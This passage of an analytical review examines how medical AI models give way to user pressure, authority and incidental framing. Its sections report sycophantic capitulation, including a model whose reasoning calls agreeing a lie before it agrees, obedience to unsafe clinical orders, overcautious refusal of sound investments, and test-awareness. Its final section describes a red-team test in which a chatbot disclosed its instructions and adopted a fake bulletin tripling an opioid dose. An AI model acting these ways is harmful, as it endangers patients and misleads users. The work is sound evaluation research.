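Every request in Peng and colleagues' test was unjustified, so a model with a perfect score might still refuse justified requests. A fair test would also include some that are justified, such as a patient asking for a scan after a sudden, severe headache with weakness on one side.

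A senior colleague can apply a different kind of pressure. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, tested nine models on 800 medical exam and research questions and challenged each answer three times. To separate giving way from ignorance, they counted only the questions that a model had first answered correctly. Their detailed results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and so are history:

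| Kind of challenge | Correct answers GPT-4o had dropped by the third challenge |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests to check | 16.2% |
| A claim that the wrong answer is safer for the patient | 58.1% |
| A plausible but false physiological argument | 63.1% |
| A statement from the "Chief of Medicine" | 96.2% |

GPT-4o had the best initial accuracy of the nine models but kept only 41.5% of its correct answers across the four kinds of challenge. Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, kept 1.55%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, each kept more than 85%. Qwen3-4B was steadier than the much larger Qwen3-30B, so greater size did not always help.

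These results seem to contradict Peng and colleagues, who found that the form of pressure hardly mattered. The reason may be that a model responds more to the speaker's rank than to the style of argument. All five tactics in their study came from a patient, while the sixfold difference for GPT-4o is between a plain request to check and an order from the top of the hospital hierarchy. Peng and colleagues also averaged over 19 models, and the sixfold difference is for only one.

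Xiao and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of holding firm, and the share of correct answers it kept under pressure rose from 1.55% to 99.84%. When shown valid evidence against its wrong answers, the trained model corrected 59.69% of them. A model trained with a rival method corrected 98.01%, but that method gave little protection against pressure.

Newer models still defer to specialists. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 dental imaging cases in March 2026. Average accuracy was 58.8% when the prompt contained no opinion about the case. It fell to 35.5% when the prompt added that a specialist considered the finding consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis. Gemini 3's accuracy halved, from 65.0% to 32.5%. DeepSeek's fell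 the least, by 15.5 percentage points.

When the researchers credited a wrong diagnosis to a specialist, the odds that the models adopted it were 2.92 times as high as when they suggested the same diagnosis without that credit. The models' own confidence ratings fell only from 89.6% to 76.7%. When the researchers cited a specialist, these ratings were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so they did not help identify errors.

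Some of this deference is reasonable. The models were already wrong in about four cases out of ten, the false diagnoses were plausible, and a specialist's opinion is usually evidence. An unsure junior dentist might well change their mind too. Geduk and colleagues left the models' reasoning features off and asked each question in a single message, so the figures may overstate the problem for models that reason before answering. The figures still show that a doctor who includes a colleague's mistaken guess in the question can get a worse answer than one who leaves it out.

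### Unsafe orders in a hospital

In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) had models play a member of hospital staff who receives a potentially unsafe instruction from other staff, such as to proceed without consent or ignore an allergy alert. The model chose among four actions, two safe and two unsafe. The researchers borrowed the pressures they put on the model from Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which volunteers obeyed orders to give what they thought were electric shocks.

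Some prompts added one of six pressures: an order from a superior, an assurance that someone else is responsible, urgency, a threat about the consequences of refusing, a claim that colleagues have already complied, or wording that makes the task sound like an impersonal process. The control condition had none. Twenty models produced 10.1 million outputs, of which 11.7% were harmful.

The pressures added little to the effect of the unsafe request itself. Without a safety reminder, 14.3% of outputs were harmful in the control condition, which contained the request but none of the six pressures. An order from a superior, the most effective pressure, raised this to 16.0%.

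Models produced harmful outputs much more often with real hospital text than with invented cases. Omar and colleagues took 100 recommendations from actual discharge notes and added a contradictory request to each. In one, the note calls for blood tests within a week, but the model is asked to reduce workload by not arranging them. Without the reminder, the rate of harmful outputs ranged from 44.4% in the control condition to 48.6% under the strongest pressure, compared with 8.8% to 10.5% in the invented cases. They suggest that an unsafe request looks legitimate when written in routine clinical language, whereas the danger was obvious in the invented cases.

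A short safety reminder, which told the model to verify or escalate if any choice conflicted with policy or patient safety, reduced harmful outputs more than removing the pressure did. With the reminder, harmful outputs fell from 14.3% to 8.3% in the control condition and from 16.0% to 9.6% under a superior's order. For the discharge notes as a whole, they fell from 46.6% to 24.5%, so about a quarter of decisions were still unsafe even though the reminder had explicitly invited the model to escalate them.

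These figures are less certain than the very large number of outputs suggests. The discharge results all come from the same 100 recommendations, and repeated runs don't show how models would respond to others. The unsafe actions were options A and B, and about nine in ten harmful outputs chose A, so a habit of picking the first option could explain part of the high baseline. The paper is also inconsistent, because it gives the overall rate without the reminder as 16.6%, which is higher than the rate in any of the seven conditions that make up the total. The small effect of pressure doesn't depend on that number, but the exact size of the baseline might.

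### Longer conversations

Some users keep pushing back after five messages. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is sincerely mistaken, never concedes, and gives a new one-sentence argument after each reply, for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that rest on a false belief and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. A model failed only if it stated the falsehood or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. Partial concessions did not count, so the definition of failure is much narrower than in MedPRESS.

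| Model | False belief: failed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: failed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

All four are commercial models from 2026. In the false-belief columns, the model was wrong from the start on between 2% and 8% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have raised its score, although a person who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88.

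A model can still give way after holding out for many turns. GPT-5.6 Terra had failed on 58 of the 100 false beliefs by turn 20, and by turn 25 it had failed on another seven, or one in six of those remaining. Few patients will argue 25 times about one fact, so the five-turn columns are probably closer to ordinary use, and the failure rates there are already high. Tang and colleagues also found that the adaptive user succeeded much more often than a script written in advance. MedPRESS uses fixed messages, so it may understate how often a persistent patient could get a model to give way.

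In one conversation, the user insists that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors under the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explains that the sensors detect metal and still holds that position firmly at turn 9, but at turn 12 it agrees with the user. In its written reasoning, it describes agreeing as a lie and plans to add a correction, but its reply leaves the correction out. Among the failures Tang and colleagues examined where they could read the model's reasoning, 50% to 89% still had the correct position in that reasoning. They conclude that the models chose to please the user. That fits poorly with earlier evidence from Shapira and colleagues that models mostly give the user's words too much weight. Neither explanation is settled, because written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer.

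Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, more than any other tactic. But the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, and may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

Longer exchanges can make models either more or less likely to give way to a user. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares them with single messages for models that answer questions about images. On pathology images, the odds that a model's reasoning would shift towards the user's view were about 2.4 times as high in longer exchanges. On the other sets of images, the odds were lower in longer exchanges. This may be because a model given a single message may not have answered yet, whereas in a longer exchange it can draw on its earlier reply.

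Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It adds that excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies have become slightly more common, which could be an early sign of overcorrection. A model can also improve on its predecessor and still fail often, as Sonnet 5's 74% failure rate on false beliefs shows. Anthropic also reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. It has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but if they grew, a good test score would be weaker evidence of how the model responds to real patients.

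OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger emerges from the wider context and no single request is explicitly harmful. The company's earlier update to ChatGPT for sensitive conversations also addressed danger that emerges gradually. The reported improvement doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra sticks to a correct answer when the user repeatedly disputes it.

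### Why did fraud warnings hold?

Before collecting data for *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) recorded a prediction that models would show their usual tendency to give way to users. The experiment used 12 investments, from a stock index fund to schemes that promised impossible returns, such as 40% a year with no volatility. The user opened half of the 3,360 conversations by asking for an honest assessment and the other half by sounding already keen to invest. In every conversation, the user's second and third messages argued for investing.

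The models' first warnings about the fraudulent schemes were about as strong for keen users as for neutral ones, averaging 4.64 and 4.57 respectively on a scale from 0 to 5. Under further pressure, the seven models switched from declining to endorse an investment to endorsing it in 9 of 3,350 observations, or 0.27%. Several of these models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, date from 2024, so the result can't be due to recent improvements.

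Powdthavee gave the same task to 1,201 American adults acting as knowledgeable advisers. Before any pressure, they endorsed the fraudulent schemes 13% to 14% of the time, while the models never did. Under pressure, between 15.7% and 25.5% of the people reported dropping their warning, compared with at most 7.9% for the models. When a model rated the people's written answers by the same rules, the human figures for keen users were lower, between 4.1% and 12.3%. The participants were not licensed advisers, so the study compares chat assistants with well-meaning friends rather than professionals.

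The models were too cautious about good investments, endorsing the low-risk funds only 44.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the human participants. Some of their resistance to fraud may come from a general reluctance to recommend anything.

The definitions of failure account for part of the gap between this study and the medical ones:

| Test | User's pushes after the opening message | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
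|---|---|---|---|
| Joy and Farhan | 4 | Any support for the unsafe belief, even with warnings | 86.8% of conversations |
| Peng and colleagues | Up to 9 | Agreeing to the scan or prescription | 0% to 100% of conversations, depending on the model |
| Xiao and colleagues | 3 | Dropping a correct answer | 96.2% of cases for GPT-4o under authority |
| Tang and colleagues | Up to 24 | Stating the false belief as a general truth | 65% to 97% of conversations |
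| Powdthavee | 2 | Endorsing an investment after first declining to | 0.27% of observations |

GPT-4o mini's fraud warnings lost an average of 2.33 points on the five-point scale the first time the user pushed back. In one conversation it dropped the warning and gave the user a checklist for how to proceed. Joy and Farhan's judge would probably have called that reply unsafe. But counting every vanished warning as a failure would raise the models' failure rate to 7.9% at most, still far below the medical figures. *FIGS* (2026) points out that earlier tests did not separate acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim, so scoring can also be too harsh on replies that are merely kind.

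The number of turns explains very little of the variation in how often models give way. In MedPRESS, the first push produced unsafe answers 58.5% of the time, while the models Powdthavee tested almost always withstood two pushes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in during ten exchanges with the patient in Peng and colleagues' study.

The choice of models can't explain the difference either, because the same model can hold firm on one subject and give way on another. Llama 3.3 70B failed in 63.5% of MedPRESS conversations, yet its fraud warnings weakened by less than a point on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in to the emergency patient in 36.0% of conversations, but its fraud warnings became slightly stronger under pressure.

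That leaves the subject and the wording of the pressure. Powdthavee suggests that fraud can be recognized by arithmetic, and that training against harmful advice takes priority over pleasing the user when the danger is clear. No one can get a 40% return with no risk, but a patient who has taken a drug before without trouble may be right about how their own body responds. This explanation is plausible, but some evidence doesn't fit it. In the fraud study, warnings about subtler schemes did not weaken more under pressure than warnings about blatant ones. In MedPRESS, models did worst on urgent symptoms, where the danger should have been clearest.

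The wording of the pushback could matter as much as the subject, since the last MedPRESS message explicitly demands agreement. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* criticises existing tests for fixing the number of turns, the content of the pushback and whether the user names an answer, without checking how much each choice affects the score. Results within medicine vary enough to support that concern. Geduk and colleagues cite a study of 200 clinical scenarios in which five leading models gave way only 7.1% of the time, and a vulnerable user, such as a medical student, swayed them more than an authority did. Measuring the effect of the subject would require testing the same models in medical and financial conversations, with the same pushback and the same definition of failure.

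## How much do framing and incidental details move a decision?

A friend's remark, an anxious sentence or a switch from "the patient" to "I" in a single message can change a model's decision without any argument from the patient, although usually it doesn't. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most detailed tests of such influences in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They studied ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, and collected their main results between 9 and 11 January.

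### A friend's remark

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They presented each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether something such as a lack of transport made care hard to reach, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion of the symptoms.

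For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: staying at home and watching the symptoms (A), an appointment in the next few weeks (B), a doctor's visit within a day or two (C), or going straight to an emergency department (D). Three physicians independently set the correct answers from clinical guidelines. They accepted only one answer for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring answers for the other half, which were borderline cases. For example, a suspected blood clot in the leg could be C or D.

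Of the four details, only the passed-on opinion had a statistically significant effect. In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's answer shifted in 8 of 240 responses without that opinion (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with it (13.3%). The raw counts give an odds ratio of 4.5. A statistical model that compares variants of the same vignette gives 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The higher estimate suggests that a few vignettes shifted easily while most never did.

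In a reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy describes a shift as an answer that differs from the baseline response to the same vignette. The baseline patient was a white man with no remark and no obstacle to care. Presumably, 30 of the 240 responses without the remark were these baselines, which can't differ from themselves. Leaving them out raises the comparison rate only to 3.8%.

Of the 32 shifted answers that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted, so a test that counts only wrong decisions would miss them. But in 24 of the 30 borderline vignettes, that range ran from seeing a doctor within two days to going to the emergency department now, so a remark from a friend with no medical knowledge could tip the choice between the two.

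The direction of the shifts is less clear than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract mentions only friends and family who played down symptoms, but the researchers used both false reassurance ("My friend said it's nothing serious") and false alarm. Of all 40 shifts, 21 went towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. These counts mix the two kinds of remark and include eight shifts that followed no remark, so they can't show how often reassurance made ChatGPT Health less cautious.

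### Clear cases

The researchers detected no such effect in clear cases where the correct answer was C or D. ChatGPT Health under-triaged these cases, meaning it recommended care that was not urgent enough, in 20 of 112 responses without the remark and 15 of 112 with it. Ramaswamy suggests that a remark can sway the recommendation when two answers are defensible, whereas clear cases carry strong clinical signals.

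That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The researchers counted any change of answer in borderline cases but only under-triage in clear ones, so they would not have counted a clear case that a remark moved from C up to D. False alarms should also reduce under-triage, which could offset the effect of reassurance.

A bigger problem is that 33 of the 35 errors came from four of the 14 vignettes, which described an asthma attack and a diabetic emergency. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, which left little room for reassurance to make its answers worse. The other ten vignettes fit Ramaswamy's explanation better. They produced two errors in 160 responses, and half of those responses followed a remark.

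The results for race are also uncertain. The data are compatible with under-triage being anywhere from about 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common among Black patients than among white patients.

### What the 52% figure rests on

The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 responses. All 64 responses came from the same two scenarios, the asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the results for each scenario:

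| Emergency | Under-triage with test results | Under-triage with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's response identified the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing. It then noted that he could still speak in full sentences and advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model recognises classic emergencies but misses those that depend on how an illness is developing. This is only a reasonable hypothesis, because they tested just two scenarios of the harder kind. The textbook cases also date from 27 January, and OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

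Combining all six scenarios gives 33 of 192, or 17%, but that is no better as a general estimate because it depends on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers chose. One reviewer pointed out that 16 variants of a vignette add little if they barely affect the answer, so 960 responses provide much less information than 960 separate cases would.

Later tests with other cases and models found lower rates of under-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, on questions about breathing problems, under-triage of high-risk cases ranged from 4 of 50 responses for ChatGPT-5.5 to 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models generally recognised emergencies well but more often confused cases suited to home care with those that needed a routine appointment.

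ChatGPT Health also made the opposite error, unnecessarily recommending a doctor in 83 of 128 responses about minor conditions, though never the emergency department. Relevant evidence reduced this error for a sore throat. The model recommended too much care in 13 of 16 responses when it had only the symptoms, and in none when the patient supplied a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count.

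### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one vignette, a 27-year-old man has thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when he added normal blood test results. Normal blood tests don't make an overdose less likely, so an incidental detail removed the safeguard.

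The researchers then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts, for a total of seven scenarios and 224 responses. The banner appeared in 41 of the responses, and it never appeared for ten of the 14 vignettes (each scenario with and without test results). For a patient whose antidepressants had failed, the test results had the opposite effect. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the results were included and in only 7 of 16 when they were left out.

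Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describing the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". Judging by the counts, they are better described as erratic. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses for actively suicidal patients with a method in mind and 23 of 96 for those without one. In each group, a single scenario accounted for every appearance. For the least severe scenario, a patient with passive thoughts of death, the alert appeared in only 2 of 32 responses. An erratic alert is still a serious fault, because neither patients nor their families can tell when it will work.

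### The dispute over answer format

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 52% figure depends heavily on how the researchers who measured it asked the question. Their prompt told ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter, ask no clarifying questions and use only the information in the message. People who ask about their health rarely impose such rules.

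The researchers first gave five models their own asthma case, 25 times with answers in prose and 25 times with a choice of lettered options. All five recommended emergency care every time in prose. With lettered options, GPT-5.2 picked emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 still picked it every time.

On the original vignettes, the effect reversed. The researchers ran six models on the baseline variant of all 60 vignettes, using four combinations of wording and answer format. For the patient wording, a language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

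| Wording and answer format | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four original emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With patient wording and free-text answers, the under-triage rate was almost the same as the original 52%, but the advice was less alarming than that rate suggests. Every answer that counted as under-triage was scored C. In the diabetic case with symptoms only, the advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for a conditional plan, so the two judge models scored this as C. About 60% of all free-text answers depended on something the patient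 still had to check or report. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and the model could revise its advice.

The direction of the effect also depends on the model. With patient wording, requiring a letter answer raised GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy from 74.2% to 86.7% but slightly lowered Gemini 3 Flash's. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on small open models, found that free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by about 17 points but lowered the larger Gemma 3 12B's by 10.

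The researchers also applied a simple classifier to the models' internal representations. While a model was processing the case, the classifier could distinguish emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whichever format the answer would take. It was less accurate at the point where the model chose a letter. The format therefore seems to interfere mainly when the model converts its reading of the case into an answer, although the researchers don't rule out other differences.

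The challenge also has limits. In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors, but they now say their results don't support this in general. Because each format produces a new answer, they also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region.

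The 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. On the four baseline variants alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one. The correct answer for the asthma attack is also open to question, because the physician who audited the replication did not agree that it required the emergency department. One dissent doesn't overturn the judgment of three colleagues working from guidelines, but the scenario behind 28 of the 33 failures may have been borderline.

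The effect of the friend's remark holds up better. Ramaswamy and colleagues required letter answers both with and without the remark, so the format can't explain the difference between the two conditions. It might still affect the size of that difference, because a slight change of inclination can change which letter the model picks but might only soften the wording of a prose answer.

A small check in the replication also suggests that framing and incidental details can change decisions even in clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original prompts for the two symptom-only emergencies in all 16 variants. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so in only 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 diabetic ones, and its answers varied particularly when the remark was present.

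The findings on crisis banners also hold, because they don't depend on how anyone converts advice into a letter. But they come from prompts in this artificial style, and they describe the product as it was in January 2026.

### Tone, typing errors and the patient's voice

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way patients write their messages affects the treatment that models recommend. They altered patients' messages and compared each model's answers to the original and altered versions. The changes included typing errors, extra white space, missing gender markers, and uncertain, dramatic or informal language. These changes made the recommendations less accurate, according to Zewe's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports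 that the study covered nine kinds of change and more than 6,700 clinical scenarios.

Other work from the first half of 2025 found similar effects. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) reports that irrelevant statements, such as a mention of an unrelated health condition, cut accuracy on exam-style questions by up to 17.9%. Neither extra medical training nor access to reference material fixed the problem. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell when the prompt stated an outside opinion assertively. These results come from older models, and newer tests are needed to show how far current models share the weakness.

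One such test uses a decision that can be close even for specialists, whether to treat or observe an unruptured brain aneurysm. This weak bulge in an artery might bleed one day, but treating it also carries risks. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, took 67 real cases from a hospital whose specialist team had recommended observation for 49 patients and treatment for 18. They presented each case to ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro in four forms: a clinician's description, the same facts in the patient's voice, and two versions of the patient's account that ended with a statement of anxiety, one about treatment and one about leaving the aneurysm alone. They ran every prompt five times and used the majority answer to reduce random variation.

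Between 78% and 97% of definite recommendations stayed the same, depending on the model and the change of wording. The rest changed in different ways for different models. When the wording changed from the clinician's voice to the patient's, Gemini withdrew its recommendation for treatment in seven cases and never added one. This was an improvement in one respect, because Gemini had previously recommended treatment more often than the specialists did, and the researchers could no longer detect that bias after the change.

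When patients said they were anxious about treatment, Claude stopped giving a definite recommendation in ten cases where it had previously recommended treatment. Narayan and colleagues criticise this as risk aversion that leaves patients without guidance when they most need it. That seems a little harsh, because a patient's fear of an operation is a legitimate consideration when the medical arguments are finely balanced, and referring the decision back to a specialist may be the best response to that fear.

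Anxiety moved 18 recommendations away from the specialists' choice and 10 towards it. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would still occur nearly one time in five, so it is weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that anxious patients get worse advice. Changing only the voice moved 20 recommendations towards the specialists' choice and 18 away from it.

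Incidental details can also come from the staff who write a patient's record. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes a study in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues created close decisions by pairing real emergency patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked models which patient should go first, then added details to the summary of the one who later got worse. Describing that patient as a heavy user of the emergency department switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%.

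Such a history could be medically relevant, so these figures don't measure framing alone. Comparing stigmatising and neutral phrases for the same idea comes closer to isolating framing, and the stigmatising phrases did more harm by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift, which fits the ChatGPT Health results.

### The clinician's question

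The way a clinician asks a question can also change the result. In *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* (2026), Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues at Stanford used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o1-mini to check whether doctors had good reason to order blood cultures (tests for bacteria in the blood). Both models date from 2024, so the accuracy figures are out of date.

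The researchers used one model to review doctors' orders and a second to check the first model's answers. When they asked the first model whether an order was appropriate, it consistently agreed with the doctors. When they warned the second model that the first might be prone to error, it overruled the first in nearly every case. The question and the warning pushed the system towards opposite conclusions about the same kind of order.

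The researchers then removed both cues. They asked only whether the patient met certain criteria for an unnamed test, and they told the second model to apply the same criteria without assuming a mistake. On 67 orders that a specialist had judged, the system recognised 77.4% of the appropriate ones but only 36.1% of the inappropriate ones. This was partly because a single favourable note was enough to approve an order, and some patients had nearly 500 notes. But the models also still tended to favour the care team's decisions. The word "sepsis" (a life-threatening response to infection) seemed to influence them too. It appeared in 34% of their explanations for approving an order and 9% of their explanations for rejecting one.

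Neutral wording therefore removed the most obvious bias but did not make the system accurate. A hospital also can't assume that the system's test results still hold after somebody rewrites the question.

### Why close cases move most

A small calculation shows why one remark can have a large effect in some cases and almost none in others. Suppose a model recommends emergency care with probability $p$, and a reassuring remark always divides the odds of that recommendation by four. The new probability $p'$ then satisfies

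$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the model was evenly split, the probability that it recommends emergency care falls from 50% to 20%. If the probability was 99%, it falls only to about 96%. A tester with a hundred responses would notice the first change but could easily miss the second, even though the failure rate in the clear case has risen from 1% to almost 4%. A missed heart attack is so much worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital that this rise could matter more than the larger shift in the evenly split case, where both answers are acceptable. Finding no effect in a small sample of clear cases is therefore not very reassuring.

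Whether a case is close also depends on the model, and a case that is clear to doctors can still be close for a model. The three physicians in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study considered the asthma attack a clear emergency, but when Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the symptom-only version with the original prompt, the models chose D in only 4 of 12 responses.

This pattern holds better for passing remarks than for sustained pressure. Most models gave way to the insistent patient in MedPRESS, even though the medical guidance was clear. Several rounds of argument can apparently change a model's answer on questions where a single remark would have little effect.

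Average rates hide much of the effect of framing and incidental details. If one patient in ten has a borderline condition, and a remark changes the advice for 10% of those patients and nobody else, the overall rate of change is 1%. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. ChatGPT-5.4 recommended observation for 38 of the 67 aneurysm patients when a clinician described them and for 38 when the patients described themselves, even though eight recommendations changed. Four patients gained a recommendation for treatment and four lost one.

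A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which cases are close. Ramaswamy compared responses within each vignette and found no significant relationship between ChatGPT Health's confidence and its accuracy. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. Running each case several times without the influence should be a better guide, because a stray remark is most likely to change the decision where the model's answers already vary. A tester can then report the effect of framing separately for close cases and for the rest.

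## What happens when users supply false facts or hidden instructions?

Pressure and framing don't change the facts of a case, but users can also supply false facts, as when a patient who is dizzy every morning tells a prescription service that he has no side effects. They can also hide instructions in the input, as when a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to the screening software. Either can lead to a wrong decision, but the model fails differently in each case, and the remedy for one does little about the other.

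### Deceived and hijacked models

A deceived model reasons soundly from false information. For example, a model might renew a patient's tablets based on false answers he gave. Renewing them would be right if the answers were true, and a doctor who heard the same answers would probably renew them too. A hijacked model instead follows instructions in text that it should have treated as data, as in a successful prompt injection.

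We can distinguish false facts from hidden instructions by asking whether the decision would be right if every factual claim in the input were true. The renewal would be right. An order to rank a CV first makes no claim about the applicant, so no fact could justify obeying it.

The patient's lie needs to be checked against something he doesn't control, such as a pharmacy record or a blood test. Separating data from instructions wouldn't help, because his answer is data and the model treated it as data. The instruction in the CV does require that separation, and it contains no claim to fact-check. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, makes the same distinction for hiring software, treating visible but fabricated claims in a résumé as a problem of truthfulness, not injection.

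Many real inputs are harder to classify. The man with chest pain might claim that a clinic took a normal heart tracing this morning. If the model then tells him to stay at home, it has accepted a claim it can't check and has also reasoned badly from it, because a single normal tracing doesn't rule out a heart attack. A note in his record saying that specialists consider him well is even harder to classify because it is neither a finding nor an order. A careful doctor would compare it with his symptoms before relying on it.

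### The Doctronic test

In January 2026, soon after Utah's prescription pilot with Doctronic began, the London security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, the researchers got the chatbot to disclose parts of its hidden instructions and then gave it a fake bulletin from a nonexistent medical authority. The chatbot accepted the bulletin and raised the standard dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid, to 30 milligrams every 12 hours, which Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* describes as triple the typical level for most adults. It also repeated false claims about vaccines and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* adds that the tripled dose appeared in the kind of clinical notes that the service forwards to a real doctor.

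Mindgard told Axios that it contacted Doctronic on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying that the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January that the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed the ticket a second time two days later.

Doctronic and Utah's AI office replied that Mindgard had not tested the system that renews prescriptions. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News that the renewal system would have rejected such prompts because it takes drugs from the patient's records, checks doses against outside databases and works from a fixed list of 190 drugs. OxyContin is a controlled drug, and Pavelle told Axios that the company's programmes exclude such drugs whatever appears in a conversation or a note. In its April letter to the state's medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce repeated that exclusion but didn't mention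 Mindgard's test.

These replies answer the most alarming interpretation of the test. If the dose comes from a record and separate code decides what reaches the pharmacy, nothing the chatbot writes can change the prescription. But that description comes from the company that built the system and the state that approved it. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) calls the difference between the two systems reassuring but not conclusive, which seems fair. Mindgard benefits from an alarming result because it sells tools and testing for this kind of weakness, and Doctronic benefits from a reassuring one.

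The test shows that outsiders could get a public medical chatbot to write down a dangerous dose by giving it a fake bulletin. It was only a demonstration, so it didn't measure how often the chatbot fails. It also mixes the two failures, because the bulletin was a false fact that the researchers used to replace the chatbot's own guidance. Comparing the chatbot to a deceived human is too generous here, because a doctor who received an unfamiliar bulletin tripling an opioid dose would look it up, and would be suspicious even if they couldn't. A doctor might also have caught the dose in the forwarded note, but the test didn't examine that.

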